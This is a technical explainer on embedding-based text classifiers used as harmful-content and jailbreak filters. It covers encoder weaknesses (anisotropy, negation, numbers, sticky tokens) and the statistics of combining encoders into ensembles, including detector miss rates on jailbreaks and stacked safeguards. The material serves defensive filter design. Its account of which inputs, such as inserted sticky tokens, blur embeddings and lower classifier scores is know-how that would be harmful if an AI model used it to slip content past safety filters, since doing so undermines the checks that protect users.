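Embeddings also tend to crowd into a narrow region of the space, which is called anisotropy. If they pointed evenly in all directions, the average cosine between unrelated texts would be about 0. *Lost in State Space* (2026) cites an average of about 0.99 when BERT's raw outputs are averaged to form embeddings. Contrastive training usually reduces crowding, according to *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), although spreading embeddings out more does not improve results on every task. In *Where A Small Language Model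 Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026), a Sentence-BERT encoder had average cosines between 0.3 and 0.5, far below those of DeBERTa, a language model used without contrastive training.

Trained encoders still differ a great deal in how close together they place texts. Chen and colleagues embedded every entry of each encoder's vocabulary as if it were a text and averaged the cosines between the vectors. The average was 0.19 for all-mpnet-base-v2, 0.53 for bge-base-en-v1.5, 0.76 for gte-base and 0.83 for e5-small. A cosine of 0.90 from all-mpnet-base-v2 therefore means that two texts are nearly identical, but from e5-small it is only slightly above average.

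A rough correction makes such figures comparable. Treat each embedding as a shared vector m plus an individual part at right angles to it. If the average cosine is c̄, then m accounts for c̄ of the squared length and the individual part for 1 − c̄. Without m, a cosine of c becomes

c′ = (c − c̄) / (1 − c̄)

Subtracting m changes the cosine of 0.90 to 0.88 for all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.41 for e5-small. A linear head makes part of this correction itself, because w · m is the same for every text and the constant b can cancel it. The head can't restore the scale, so it still needs larger weights unless the developer rescales the embeddings.

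*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) provides the best evidence that crowding distorts similarity. It compared 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders. On the crowded encoders, measures based on how a vector's entries rank beat cosine by around 20% on average. Removing the few dominant directions improved cosine's results and eliminated most of that advantage.

But crowding doesn't explain the polar bear headlines. Correcting for bge-base-en-v1.5's average of 0.53 lowers the paraphrase's cosine from 0.88 to 0.75 and the negation's from 0.96 to 0.92. The formula subtracts the same amount from every cosine and divides by the same number, so it can't change which text is closer.

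### Negation

The broadest test of such changes comes from Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*. They started with pairs of paraphrases, converted one sentence of each pair into a graph of who does what to whom, changed one thing in the graph, and generated a new sentence from it. This new sentence, the foil, looks like the original but means something else. Two annotators checked 200 of the 13,193 foils and agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them. An encoder is "confused" if it places the original at least as close to the foil as to the true paraphrase. These are the rates across 29 encoders, with invented examples that start from "The big snake bites the tiger":

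| Change | Example of a foil | Confused |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | The small snake bites the tiger | 30.96% |
| Negation | The big snake does not bite the tiger | 29.17% |
| Role swap | The tiger bites the big snake | 20.84% |
| Detail removed | The big snake bites | 10.33% |
| Broader word | The big animal bites the tiger | 8.69% |

An encoder that picked at random would be wrong half the time. The low rates in the last two rows are weak evidence that encoders detect ordinary omissions. Li and colleagues kept only foils that a separate model confidently judged to contradict the original. Leaving out a detail usually contradicts nothing, so the test excluded most ordinary omissions.

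Encoders differed widely. Li and colleagues combined two accuracy measures into one score and used two sets of paraphrases, one of which shared far fewer words with the original texts. On that harder set, sentence-t5-large scored 0.80 and the weakest encoder scored 0.34. On the easier set, most encoders scored above 0.90. Both sets used the same kinds of foils, so the score depends partly on how much the paraphrase's wording differs from the original. The hard case for a filter is a harmful text that shares its wording with harmless texts and little with the harmful examples the head was trained on.

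Cao's larger experiment, which tested eight recent encoders on sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, had similar results. When the two sentences were close paraphrases, the encoders placed the paraphrase closer than a negated copy in 77.25% of cases. When people had rated the two sentences as nearly unrelated, the negated copy was closer in 99.27% of cases. Search requires the second result, but it means that topic almost always affects the distance more than "not" does.

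Cao also proposes a repair that leaves the encoder unchanged. For each position k in the embedding, he measures how much that position contributes, on average, to putting the paraphrase closer than the negation. Call this v_k, rescaled so that the largest value is 1. Each position then gets the weight

w_k = exp(a v_k) / Σ exp(a v_i)

where a controls how strongly the weights favour useful positions. Accuracy on the close paraphrases rose from 77.25% to 81.93%, and the correlation with human similarity ratings fell by about one point. On a harder test that mixes negations with antonyms and offers three candidates, weights learned from 200 examples raised accuracy from 59% to 74%. With 1,000 examples it reached 75%.

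Since re-weighting adds no information, these gains mean that the embeddings already contained much of what was needed, but cosine gave it too little weight. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) supports this for the text half of encoders that match captions to images, where adding "not" to a concept moves the embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. A logistic regression head learns its own weight for every position, so it should be able to find that direction without separate re-weighting if it has enough negated examples. Re-weighting seems more useful for detectors that only compare a message with stored prompts, like the codebook detector described earlier.

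*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri, 2026) describes a newer method that tries to measure sensitivity to negation without paraphrases or labels. The method inserts either an article or the word "not" at random places in Dutch and English sentences. It then plots how similar the altered sentences remain to the originals, with one "concept separation curve" for each kind of insertion. An overlap of 0 between the curves means that "not" has a clearly different effect from "the", and an overlap of 1 means that both have the same effect.

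| Model | Short Dutch skill descriptions | Dutch web text | English web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroNLP (Dutch) | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| LaBSE (multilingual) | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| TF-IDF (word counts) | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| MPNet | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The encoders differ greatly, and GroNLP's results show how much depends on the language. But the measure is flawed, because random insertion often produces ungrammatical sentences, and TF-IDF does well on the short texts even though it only counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. A low overlap may therefore reflect how rare "not" is in those texts.

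MPNet's result is the hardest to believe. Some of its altered sentences had a cosine near −1 with the original, which would be very strange after inserting one word and may point to an error in the set-up. The result also conflicts with Li and colleagues, who single out all-mpnet-base-v2 as robust across all their changes. But in Cao's tests, the same encoder had the lowest accuracy of ten on simple negation and scored at chance on the harder set, so how well it appears to handle negation clearly depends on the test. Keuren and colleagues themselves warn that their measure doesn't predict performance on other tasks.

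### Numbers

Encoders also often handle numbers poorly. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differ only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. An encoder gets a question right if the question's vector has a higher cosine similarity with the correct answer's vector than with the wrong one's. The average accuracy of 13 encoders over 18 number formats was 0.54, and guessing would give 0.5.

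Encoders built on large language models did better than the average on decimals such as 0.8, scoring between 65% and 74%, while all-MiniLM-L6-v2 stayed between 49% and 53% in every format. On four-digit numbers, all 13 encoders scored between 48% and 52%.

The words around a number seem to reduce its effect on the vector. When Deng and colleagues put neighbouring numbers into an otherwise identical sentence about shareholdings, the cosines from Qwen3-Embedding-8B were close to 1. Embedding the numbers alone gave lower cosines. Removing context from the questions and answers also improved accuracy for most encoders.

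This is a hard test for cosine similarity, though, because the encoder must place "over 15%" closer to 20% than to 5%, which requires a comparison. An embedding could record the numbers exactly and still fail. A classifier head trained on the embeddings would only need to learn which values matter.

Deng and colleagues tried to predict the number from the embedding with a linear formula, but the adjusted R² scores they report are unusable as they stand, because they range from 1.01 to 4.98 and a valid score can't exceed 1. This probably happened because the standard adjustment breaks down when there are more embedding dimensions than test examples. Undoing the adjustment, assuming 300 test answers, gives an ordinary R² of about 0.76 for MPNet and 0.88 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, where 1 is a perfect prediction. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2 it gives −0.13, which is worse than always guessing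 the average. If this reconstruction is right, a linear head could recover the number from the embeddings of some encoders that nearly fail the retrieval test.

### Sticky tokens

Chen and colleagues found that some tokens, called sticky tokens, distort the similarity between sentences. In sentence-t5-base, repeatedly adding the Romanian word "lucrarea" to one of two sentences pulls their cosine similarity towards about 0.8, the average cosine similarity between the encoder's vocabulary entries. Sticky tokens receive unusually large attention weights, so they outweigh the other words in the final vector.

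This is the one study here that also measured classification. Chen and colleagues added sticky tokens, or the same number of ordinary ones, to texts from public benchmarks until they made up 10% of the original length:

| Encoder and task | Unchanged | Ordinary tokens | Sticky tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-base, medical search | 28.6 | 28.5 | 13.7 |
| sentence-t5-base, sorting bank queries | 76.6 | 75.7 | 75.2 |
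| e5-mistral-7b-instruct, recognising emotions | 48.4 | 46.9 | 40.2 |
| UAE-Large-V1, sorting bank queries | 87.7 | 86.1 | 86.6 |

For sentence-t5-base, the same tokens that halved the search score lowered the classifier's score by only 1.4 points, compared with 0.9 for ordinary tokens. Search results alone would have greatly overstated the damage to this classifier. With e5-mistral-7b-instruct, the classifier lost 8.2 points, compared with 1.5 for ordinary tokens. If the training texts also contained the added tokens, the heads may have learned to allow for them, and a filter trained on clean text could do worse.

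### Which gaps another encoder could fill

The studies above differ in how much hope they give that another encoder would keep what the existing one blurs:

| Kind of input | Spread between encoders | Could adding an encoder help? |
|---|---|---|
| Sticky tokens | Mostly different lists, with some overlap within model families | Yes, if the encoder is from another family |
| Negation mixed with antonyms (Cao) | 31% to 82% correct, chance 33% | Yes, with a stronger encoder |
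| Decimals such as 0.8 (Deng and colleagues) | 50% to 74% correct, chance 50% | Yes, with one built on a large language model |
| Four-digit numbers (Deng and colleagues) | 48% to 52% correct, chance 50% | Not with any of the 13 tested |
| Negation against a change of topic (Cao) | Negated copy closer in 99% of cases on average | Unlikely |

One sentence in a long text can also have little effect on the vector, a weakness shared at least among encoders that average their token vectors. For all these shared weaknesses, a second encoder mostly adds another vector with the same fault, whether the developer joins the two embeddings or gives each its own head. Splitting long texts, or training the head on examples of the distinction the encoders miss, is more likely to help.

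Both categories of weakness, universal and varying, are provisional. The negation and number studies compared cosines and didn't train a classifier, so a weakness that looks universal there may disappear once a classifier head learns from labelled examples. Cao's re-weighting makes that likely for much of negation, and the reconstructed R² scores make it plausible for numbers. The varying weaknesses are uncertain because, as with the tokenizer tests, average scores don't show whether two encoders fail on the same texts.

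## The redundancy argument in probabilities

The case for adding encoders rests on three premises:

1. Every encoder has blind spots.
2. Separately trained encoders have different blind spots.
3. The filter flags a text if any of its classifiers flags it.

If these hold, a harmful text gets through only if it falls in every encoder's blind spot. The argument is easiest to follow when each encoder has its own head. Each encoder-head pair is then a complete classifier, called a member of the ensemble.

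The reasoning is valid, but it does not determine how large the overlap is. The tokenizer and embedding studies support the first premise well, but they support the second only partly because they compare average scores. The developer chooses whether the third premise holds, and making it hold causes more false alarms.

### Two classifiers, one set of texts

Take only the harmful texts. Let A be 1 if the first classifier misses a text and 0 if it catches it, and let B be the same for the second. The averages of A and B are the two miss rates, p₁ and p₂. The product A·B is 1 only when both classifiers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. Covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages:

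cov(A, B) = P(both miss) − p₁p₂

The error correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the standard deviations of A and B. A variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

For two classifiers that each miss 10% of harmful texts, the first term is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. These are the results for 1,000 harmful texts:

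| ρ | Both miss | Only the first misses | Only the second misses | Both catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 63 | 63 | 837 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 36 | 36 | 864 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

So the joint miss rate is 1.0% if the errors are independent, 3.7% at ρ = 0.3 and 6.4% at ρ = 0.6. Even the modest correlation of 0.3 makes the pair miss almost four times as often as multiplying the two miss rates would suggest.

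In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) apply the same formula to safeguards stacked around a language model. They note that the usual advice to stack safeguards assumes ρ = 0, and that the formula is exact only if both members judge the same input. A safeguard that rewrites the prompt breaks this condition because it changes what the next one receives. Encoders that read the same message in parallel meet it.

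The formula also shows that the most accurate candidate isn't always the best addition. Suppose the existing classifier misses 10%. Adding a second one that also misses 10%, with ρ = 0.6, gives a joint miss rate of 6.4%. Adding one that misses 20%, with ρ = 0.2, gives 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 4.4%.

A low ρ can be misleading when the miss rates differ, though, because the joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of the two, which limits how high ρ can go. Alotaibi and Ahmed give this limit as a reason not to compare raw correlations across pairs. On ToxicChat, Galinkin and Sablotny's Snowflake detector missed 81.3% of jailbreaks and their NVE5 detector missed 29.7%. If the errors were independent, the pair would miss 24.1%. If the Snowflake detector also missed every jailbreak that NVE5 missed, so that it added nothing, the pair would miss 29.7%, and ρ would be only 0.31. The pair must miss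 at least 11.0%, since the two miss rates add up to 111%. The published rates are consistent with any joint miss rate from 11.0% to 29.7%.

### Any, most or all

With three members, the developer has to decide how many flags it takes to block a text. Suppose each member misses 10% of harmful texts and flags 1% of harmless ones, all independently. If one flag is enough, a harmful text gets through only when all three miss it, which happens in 0.1³ = 0.1% of cases. A harmless text passes only if all three leave it alone, so the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%. A majority vote fails on a harmful text when exactly two members miss it or all three do:

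3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Requiring all three to flag means that any single miss lets the text through, which gives 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

Now suppose the blind spots overlap, so that all three members miss the same 3.23% of harmful texts and each independently misses 7% of the rest. Each member still misses 10% overall, and the error correlation of every pair is 0.3.

| Rule | Missed, independent | False positives, independent | Missed, shared blind spot |
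|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 0.1% | 2.97% | 3.3% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 0.03% | 4.6% |
| All must flag | 27.1% | 0.0001% | 22.2% |

Correlation weakens the any-flag rule most. The rule lets through 33 times as many harmful texts as it would if members missed texts independently, and almost all of them come from the shared blind spot. The third member adds little, because two would already bring the miss rate down to 3.7%. Correlation improves the strictest rule, since members that catch the same texts agree more often.

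Pairwise correlations don't fully determine these results. If three classifiers each miss 10% of texts and every pair has ρ = 0.3, all three could miss anywhere from 0% to 3.7% of the same texts, depending on how much the overlaps between pairs fall on the same texts.

False alarms accumulate under the any-flag rule, and can do so faster than expected. Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack had seven safeguards, four of which had thresholds set to block only 1% of an outside collection of ordinary instructions. The stack wrongly refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with 60% estimated from the safeguards' separate results. Some of the safeguards changed the prompt or the model's output instead of classifying text, so a set of embedding classifiers should raise fewer false alarms, but combining thresholds that look safe individually may still produce too many.

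### Equal false-positive rates

A fair comparison between the any-flag rule and a single classifier sets the thresholds so that both have the same false-positive rate. In the table above, the any-flag rule misses only 0.1% where the single classifier misses 10%, but it also flags 3% of harmless texts where the single classifier flags 1%. Lowering the single classifier's threshold until it also flagged 3% would let it catch more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) take a similar precaution in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* when they compare ways of filtering data by votes. They make every method keep the same number of examples, so the results differ only because of which examples each method keeps.

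How much the gain shrinks depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose each member's scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve for harmless texts and another of the same width for harmful texts. For a member to miss 10% and falsely flag 1%, the centres of the curves must lie 3.61 standard deviations apart. The developer can then choose thresholds that give each rule a total false-positive rate of 1%:

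| Rule | False positives per member | Missed per member | Missed by the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Any flag | 0.33% | 18.5% | 0.6% |
| Majority | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| All must flag | 21.5% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Most of the apparent difference between the rules came from their thresholds. Requiring all three classifiers to flag a text now misses 0.7% instead of 27.1%, and majority voting does best. The any-flag rule misses six times as many texts as before, but it still does much better than a single classifier.

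That improvement relies on independence. If two members under the any-flag rule have ρ = 0.6 for their misses and independent false alarms, their combined miss rate is 6.4% and their combined false-positive rate is 1.99%. In the same bell-curve model, a single classifier with its threshold lowered to give the same false-positive rate misses 6.0%, so adding the second encoder is slightly worse than lowering the threshold. The two options perform equally well at a ρ of about 0.56.

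The second encoder could still be worth adding, because members that miss the same texts may also raise the same false alarms. If their false alarms also have a correlation of 0.6, the pair flags only 1.4% of harmless texts. A single classifier with that false alarm rate misses 7.9% of harmful texts.

The bell curves may also overstate how much a single classifier gains from a lower threshold, because they put missed texts just below it, where a small adjustment catches many of them. In a true blind spot, harmful texts get the same scores as harmless ones. If all of a classifier's misses were in such blind spots, doubling its false-positive rate from 1% to 2% would only reduce its miss rate from 10% to 9.9%, and a second encoder that catches a third of those texts would be well worth having. Redundancy is therefore more useful against blind spots than against ordinary errors near the threshold.

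### Averaging the scores

Instead of counting flags, the developer can average the members' scores. Suppose each score is the ideal score plus an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of n errors consists of n variances, σ² each, and n(n−1) covariances, ρσ² each. Averaging divides the sum by n, and so its variance by n²:

variance of average = (nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²) / n² = σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/n)

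Adding members shrinks only the second term. The part of the error that all members share, ρσ², remains however many there are.

With independent errors the variance would be σ²/n. The effective number of members is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.54 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.88 | 1.36 |
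| 5 | 5 | 2.27 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.70 | 1.56 |
| No limit | No limit | 3.33 | 1.67 |

At ρ = 0.6, five encoders are equivalent to 1.47 independent encoders, and adding more cannot raise that number above 1/ρ = 1.67. Two encoders are already equivalent to 1.25, which is three quarters of that limit.

The formula also works for yes-or-no errors. It is standard in survey statistics, and researchers have recently applied it to panels of language-model judges. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges, made from five models with two prompts each, decide which of two responses was better. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21 across 1,133 pairs of responses, so the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

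Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In their test on 400 pairs, a panel of three leading models had an effective number of only 1.41 but an accuracy of 93.3%. A panel of eleven judges, which combined stronger and weaker models, had an effective number of 3.83 but an accuracy of 91.5%. The larger panel's errors were more independent, but that didn't make up for the weaker models making more of them.

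The effective number can rise as an ensemble gets worse, because the average correlation over all pairs of members can be low even when a group of them fails together. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct answers on examples where judges with a strong bias towards one position in the prompt had supported the originally correct response. With 20% of the answers reversed, the correlation between the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the majority was wrong on almost all the reversed examples.

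### What disagreement is worth

An identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994 gives another view of averaging, one text at a time. Let y be 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one, let pᵢ be member i's score, and let p̄ be the average score. Then

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The ensemble's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their scores. To prove this, we write pᵢ − y as (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − y), square it, and average over the members. The cross term disappears because deviations from an average sum to zero. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves the same result for weighted averages.

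Suppose three members give a harmful text scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. The variance of the scores around their mean of 0.6 is 0.06, so the ensemble's squared error is 0.22 − 0.06 = 0.16. This is lower than the members' average error but higher than the best member's error of 0.01.

The spread is never negative, so the squared error of the averaged score is never higher than the members' average squared error. This holds whether or not the members are independent. Correlated errors reduce the benefit of averaging, because members that make the same errors give similar scores and leave little spread to subtract. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses this form of the identity for averaged probabilities of a yes-or-no outcome.

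But the identity holds only for squared error and a plain average. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, complain that people often cite it as the reason all ensembles work. They derive similar identities for other losses, each with its own way of combining scores. For cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimizes, the right combination is a rescaled geometric mean. With two labels, this is the same as averaging the heads' totals z before converting them to scores between 0 and 1.

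No such identity exists for the count of wrong verdicts, which the miss rate measures. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and three members give a harmful text scores of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10. Two of them catch it, but the average is 0.40, so the ensemble misses it. The squared error still improves, from a member average of 0.405 to 0.36 for the ensemble. *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) notes that a classification ensemble can make more errors than its average member. Disagreement can move either a wrong verdict or a right one across the threshold, so it can help or hurt. Wood and colleagues advise against simply maximizing diversity even where an exact identity holds, because diversity has to be traded off against how well the individual members fit the data.

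### The jury theorem

The classic result on majority voting is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that each voter is right with a probability above one half and that the voters err independently. The majority's accuracy then rises with the number of voters and approaches 100%. If each member independently misses 10% of harmful texts, a majority vote misses 2.8% with three members, 0.9% with five and 0.09% with nine.

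Blind spots can violate both assumptions. An encoder may catch 90% of harmful texts overall but only 40% of those in some unusual format. If three encoders share this weakness and vote independently, a majority catches 35% of such texts, and with nine encoders it catches 27%. The theorem's effect reverses because each encoder catches less than half of these texts, so each added pair makes the majority vote worse. Under the any-flag rule, adding encoders still helps, and three of them catch 78%.

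*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested the independence assumption on nine language models from seven families. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. The models averaged about 68% accuracy. Kohli then simulated independent voters with the same error patterns, treating pairs with higher and lower human agreement separately. The majority vote of these simulated voters was about 94% accurate. The real panel scored 72.0%, almost the same as its best member's 71.8%.

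The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. On two other sets of sentences, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A developer needs labelled data to identify the best judge, but anyone who trains a classifier has some.

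These judges are language models that answer in words, so their correlations are weak evidence about the ρ of any particular pair of encoders. But the experiment shows that a real vote can fall far short of the accuracy the jury theorem predicts, even at a correlation that doesn't look extreme.

### A shared factor behind the errors

The formulas so far take ρ as given. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, model where it might come from. In their model, each text has a hidden quality U, which one can think of as how easy the text is for every member. Member j's result on the text depends on

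Zⱼ = √ρ·U + √(1−ρ)·ξⱼ

where U and ξⱼ are independent random numbers from a standard normal curve, and ξⱼ belongs to that member alone. The member errs if Zⱼ falls below a cut-off chosen to match its overall error rate. A text with a very low U defeats nearly everyone.

This ρ is the correlation between the hidden values Zⱼ. It is higher than the error correlation, and confusing the two gives badly wrong results. For members with an error rate of 10%, a hidden correlation of 0.6 gives an error correlation of about 0.32, and an error correlation of 0.6 requires a hidden correlation of about 0.87.

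Once U is fixed, the members err independently, so in a very large ensemble the share of wrong members settles at a value that depends only on U. The majority fails on texts whose U is low enough to push that share above one half. If every member has accuracy α, the error rate of an unlimited ensemble is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. For α = 0.9, this floor is 1.0% at a hidden correlation of 0.3, 4.9% at 0.6 and 8.8% at 0.9. Turkmen and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the verdicts does better, provided that the two labels are equally common and members err equally often on both. Few filters meet those conditions, because harmless messages vastly outnumber harmful ones.

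The hidden factor explains why large ensembles stop improving, but it isn't what picks the members. For that, Turkmen and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much a set of verdicts reduces the uncertainty about the correct label. Their procedure starts with the most informative model and repeatedly adds the one that contributes the most information beyond what the chosen models already supply. If errors don't depend on the label, that contribution is

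information about the label − overlap with the chosen members' verdicts + overlap with the chosen members' errors

The sign is plus because knowing how members err together makes their verdicts easier to interpret. A common shortcut leaves out the last term. In the experiments, this shortcut favoured weak models because their verdicts differed from the others'. If all errors were independent, choosing the most accurate models would be optimal.

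Turkmen and colleagues tried the method with 12 language models on 8,366 true-or-false statements made from medical exam questions. The average hidden correlation was 0.55. They estimated the information on 80% of the statements and measured errors on the rest:

| Members | Most accurate models | Shortcut | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 3 | 17.4% | 17.1% | 16.4% |
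| 5 | 17.0% | 17.3% | 16.3% |
| 12 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 18.8% |

Careful selection gained 0.8 percentage points over the best single model but required five times as many calls. Using all 12 models was worse than using one, partly because of how the program combined their verdicts. It looked up which label had been more common for each pattern of verdicts, but 12 models can produce 4,096 patterns, too many to learn from fewer than 7,000 statements.

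In their test closest to text filtering, the 12 models classified film reviews as positive or negative. The models were between 91% and 96% accurate, and their average hidden correlation was 0.90. If every model were 94% accurate, then by the formula even an unlimited ensemble would only cut the error rate from 6% to 5.1%. The measured gains were also small, often within the noise.

### What a correlated member still adds

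A floor on majority voting doesn't make a second encoder useless. Under the any-flag rule, Alotaibi and Ahmed write the reduction in the miss rate as

p₁ × (1 − P(second misses | first misses))

The probability in the formula is the share of the first classifier's misses that the second also misses. If both classifiers have a miss rate of 10% and ρ = 0.6, this share is 64%. The second classifier therefore catches 36% of what the first misses, which lowers the miss rate by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9 points if their errors were independent. Positive correlation shrinks the gain, but before the developer resets the thresholds, adding the second classifier still lowers the miss rate unless it misses everything the first one does.

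## Joining several embeddings before one classifier

In feature-level fusion, the developer joins the embeddings from several encoders into one longer list of numbers and trains a single classifier head on it. The head can then classify a text by combining signs that would be too weak in any one embedding alone.

### Scale, join, train

Suppose one encoder gives 384 numbers per text and another gives 768. The developer first scales each embedding to a Euclidean length of 1. *Sentence Meta-Embeddings for Unsupervised Semantic Textual Similarity* (2019) uses this step to give every encoder equal weight. Without it, an encoder whose vectors were ten times as long would dominate, because the head could get the same effect from them with weights a tenth as large, and the L2 penalty on those weights would be 100 times smaller.

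The developer then writes the two embeddings one after the other (concatenation), which gives 1,152 numbers, and trains a head on labelled examples in this form. In logistic regression, the weight vector splits into one part for each encoder:

z = w₁ · e₁ + w₂ · e₂ + b

This is close to adding the totals of two separate heads, except that both parts are trained together. Other heads can also use combinations of numbers from the two encoders. For example, a decision tree can learn to flag a text only when one number from the first encoder is high and one from the second is low.

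One encoder can have more influence than another even when their embeddings have equal lengths, because some encoders place their embeddings closer together. Chen and colleagues measured average cosines that correspond to average squared distances of 0.34 for e5-small and 1.62 for all-mpnet-base-v2. If the two were joined, all-mpnet-base-v2 would account for 83% of the average squared distance. Subtracting each encoder's average embedding before scaling removes most of this imbalance.

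### Why distances grow

Coates and Bollegala (2018), in *Frustratingly Easy Meta-Embedding*, show that squared distances add when embeddings are concatenated. If two texts are d₁ apart in one space and d₂ apart in the other, their joined distance is

d = √(d₁² + d₂²)

The harmful and harmless texts in the earlier example were 0.2 apart. If a second encoder puts them 0.6 apart, their joined distance is √(0.04 + 0.36) = 0.63. The head can then set their totals 4 apart with a weight vector of length 6.3 instead of 20, which makes the penalty ten times smaller.

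The second encoder alone would have needed a length of 6.7, so nearly all of the improvement comes from how much better it separates this pair. Joining is useful because the first encoder may separate another pair better, and the developer doesn't know in advance which encoder will separate which texts. The joined distance is never smaller than the larger of the two encoders' distances. It is zero only if each encoder gives the two texts identical embeddings, so the minimum error rate for texts with identical embeddings now applies only to texts that none of the encoders separates.

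Some methods, such as the one in *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025), also scale the joined vector back to length 1. The cosine between two joined vectors is then the average of the encoders' cosines. In the example, the average of 0.98 and 0.82 is 0.90, so the distance is 0.45 and w must have length 8.9. All distances shrink by the same factor, but an unchanged penalty coefficient now produces twice the penalty. Halving the coefficient offsets this.

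### When the head relies on one encoder

A joined embedding can preserve a distinction that the head has not learned to use. In the example, the shortest weight vector that separates the totals by 4 has a length of 2 in the first encoder's part and 6 in the second's. Each encoder's contribution to the gap is proportional to the squared distance in its part, so the second encoder supplies 90% of it.

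Suppose a new harmful text falls in the second encoder's blind spot. The second encoder gives it the same embedding as a harmless text, while the first puts the two 0.6 apart, in the same direction as before. The totals differ by only 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. A head trained on the first encoder alone would have a weight vector of length 20, so its totals would differ by 20 × 0.6 = 12. Unless the training data includes examples that only the first encoder separates, the joined head will give that encoder too little weight.

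The problem can be worse if the encoders learn along with the head. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proves, for a simplified kind of data, that networks trained jointly on several kinds of input learn to use only some of them. According to *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026), the input that reduces the loss fastest drives training, and the others get only weak updates. Frozen encoders can't compete this way. Logistic regression with a penalty also has a single best solution, regardless of which encoder reduces the loss first. But the imbalance in the example is part of that solution, so freezing the encoders doesn't remove it.

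### More numbers, same labels

Adding an encoder can lower a classifier's accuracy in practice, because the head has to learn which inputs to ignore from a limited number of labelled texts. *What Makes Training Multi-Modal Classification Networks Hard?* (2019) points out that a classifier can always ignore every input but one, so the extra encoder does not lower the best accuracy the classifier could reach in principle.

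Irrelevant differences add up in the same way as relevant ones. If a harmless rewording moves each of two embeddings by 0.3, it moves the joined one by 0.42. The extra numbers also give the head more chance patterns to fit. Liu and Jiang (2026), in *When More Foundation Models Means Less*, give a formula for the cost in a simple case, linear regression without a penalty on k independent, normally distributed numbers. With n labelled examples, the expected squared error on new data is

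ν² × (n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

where ν² is the error that would remain with unlimited labels. Adding the 768-number encoder to the 384-number one raises k from 384 to 1,152. To pay for itself, it must lower ν² by the amount in the last column:

| Labelled texts | Error with 384 numbers | Error with 1,152 numbers | Cut in ν² needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.238 ν² | 2.360 ν² | 48% |
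| 5,000 | 1.083 ν² | 1.299 ν² | 17% |
| 26,000 | 1.015 ν² | 1.046 ν² | 3% |

A penalty on long weight vectors reduces this effect, so the table probably overstates it for a real filter. The effect still depends on the number of labels. Adding a second encoder does little harm in this respect with the 26,000 prompts that Ahmed and colleagues had, but it may do more with 2,000.

A joined embedding can be shortened without using labels. In *Compressed Concatenation of Small Embedding Models*, Ben Ayad, Dinzinger and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer network on 500,000 Wikipedia passages to compress joined embeddings while keeping the cosines between passages the same. On six search tests scored from 0 to 100, the encoder arctic-m averaged 50.7 and bge-small averaged 49.1. Their joined embedding averaged 52.0 with 1,152 numbers and 51.8 after compression to 384.

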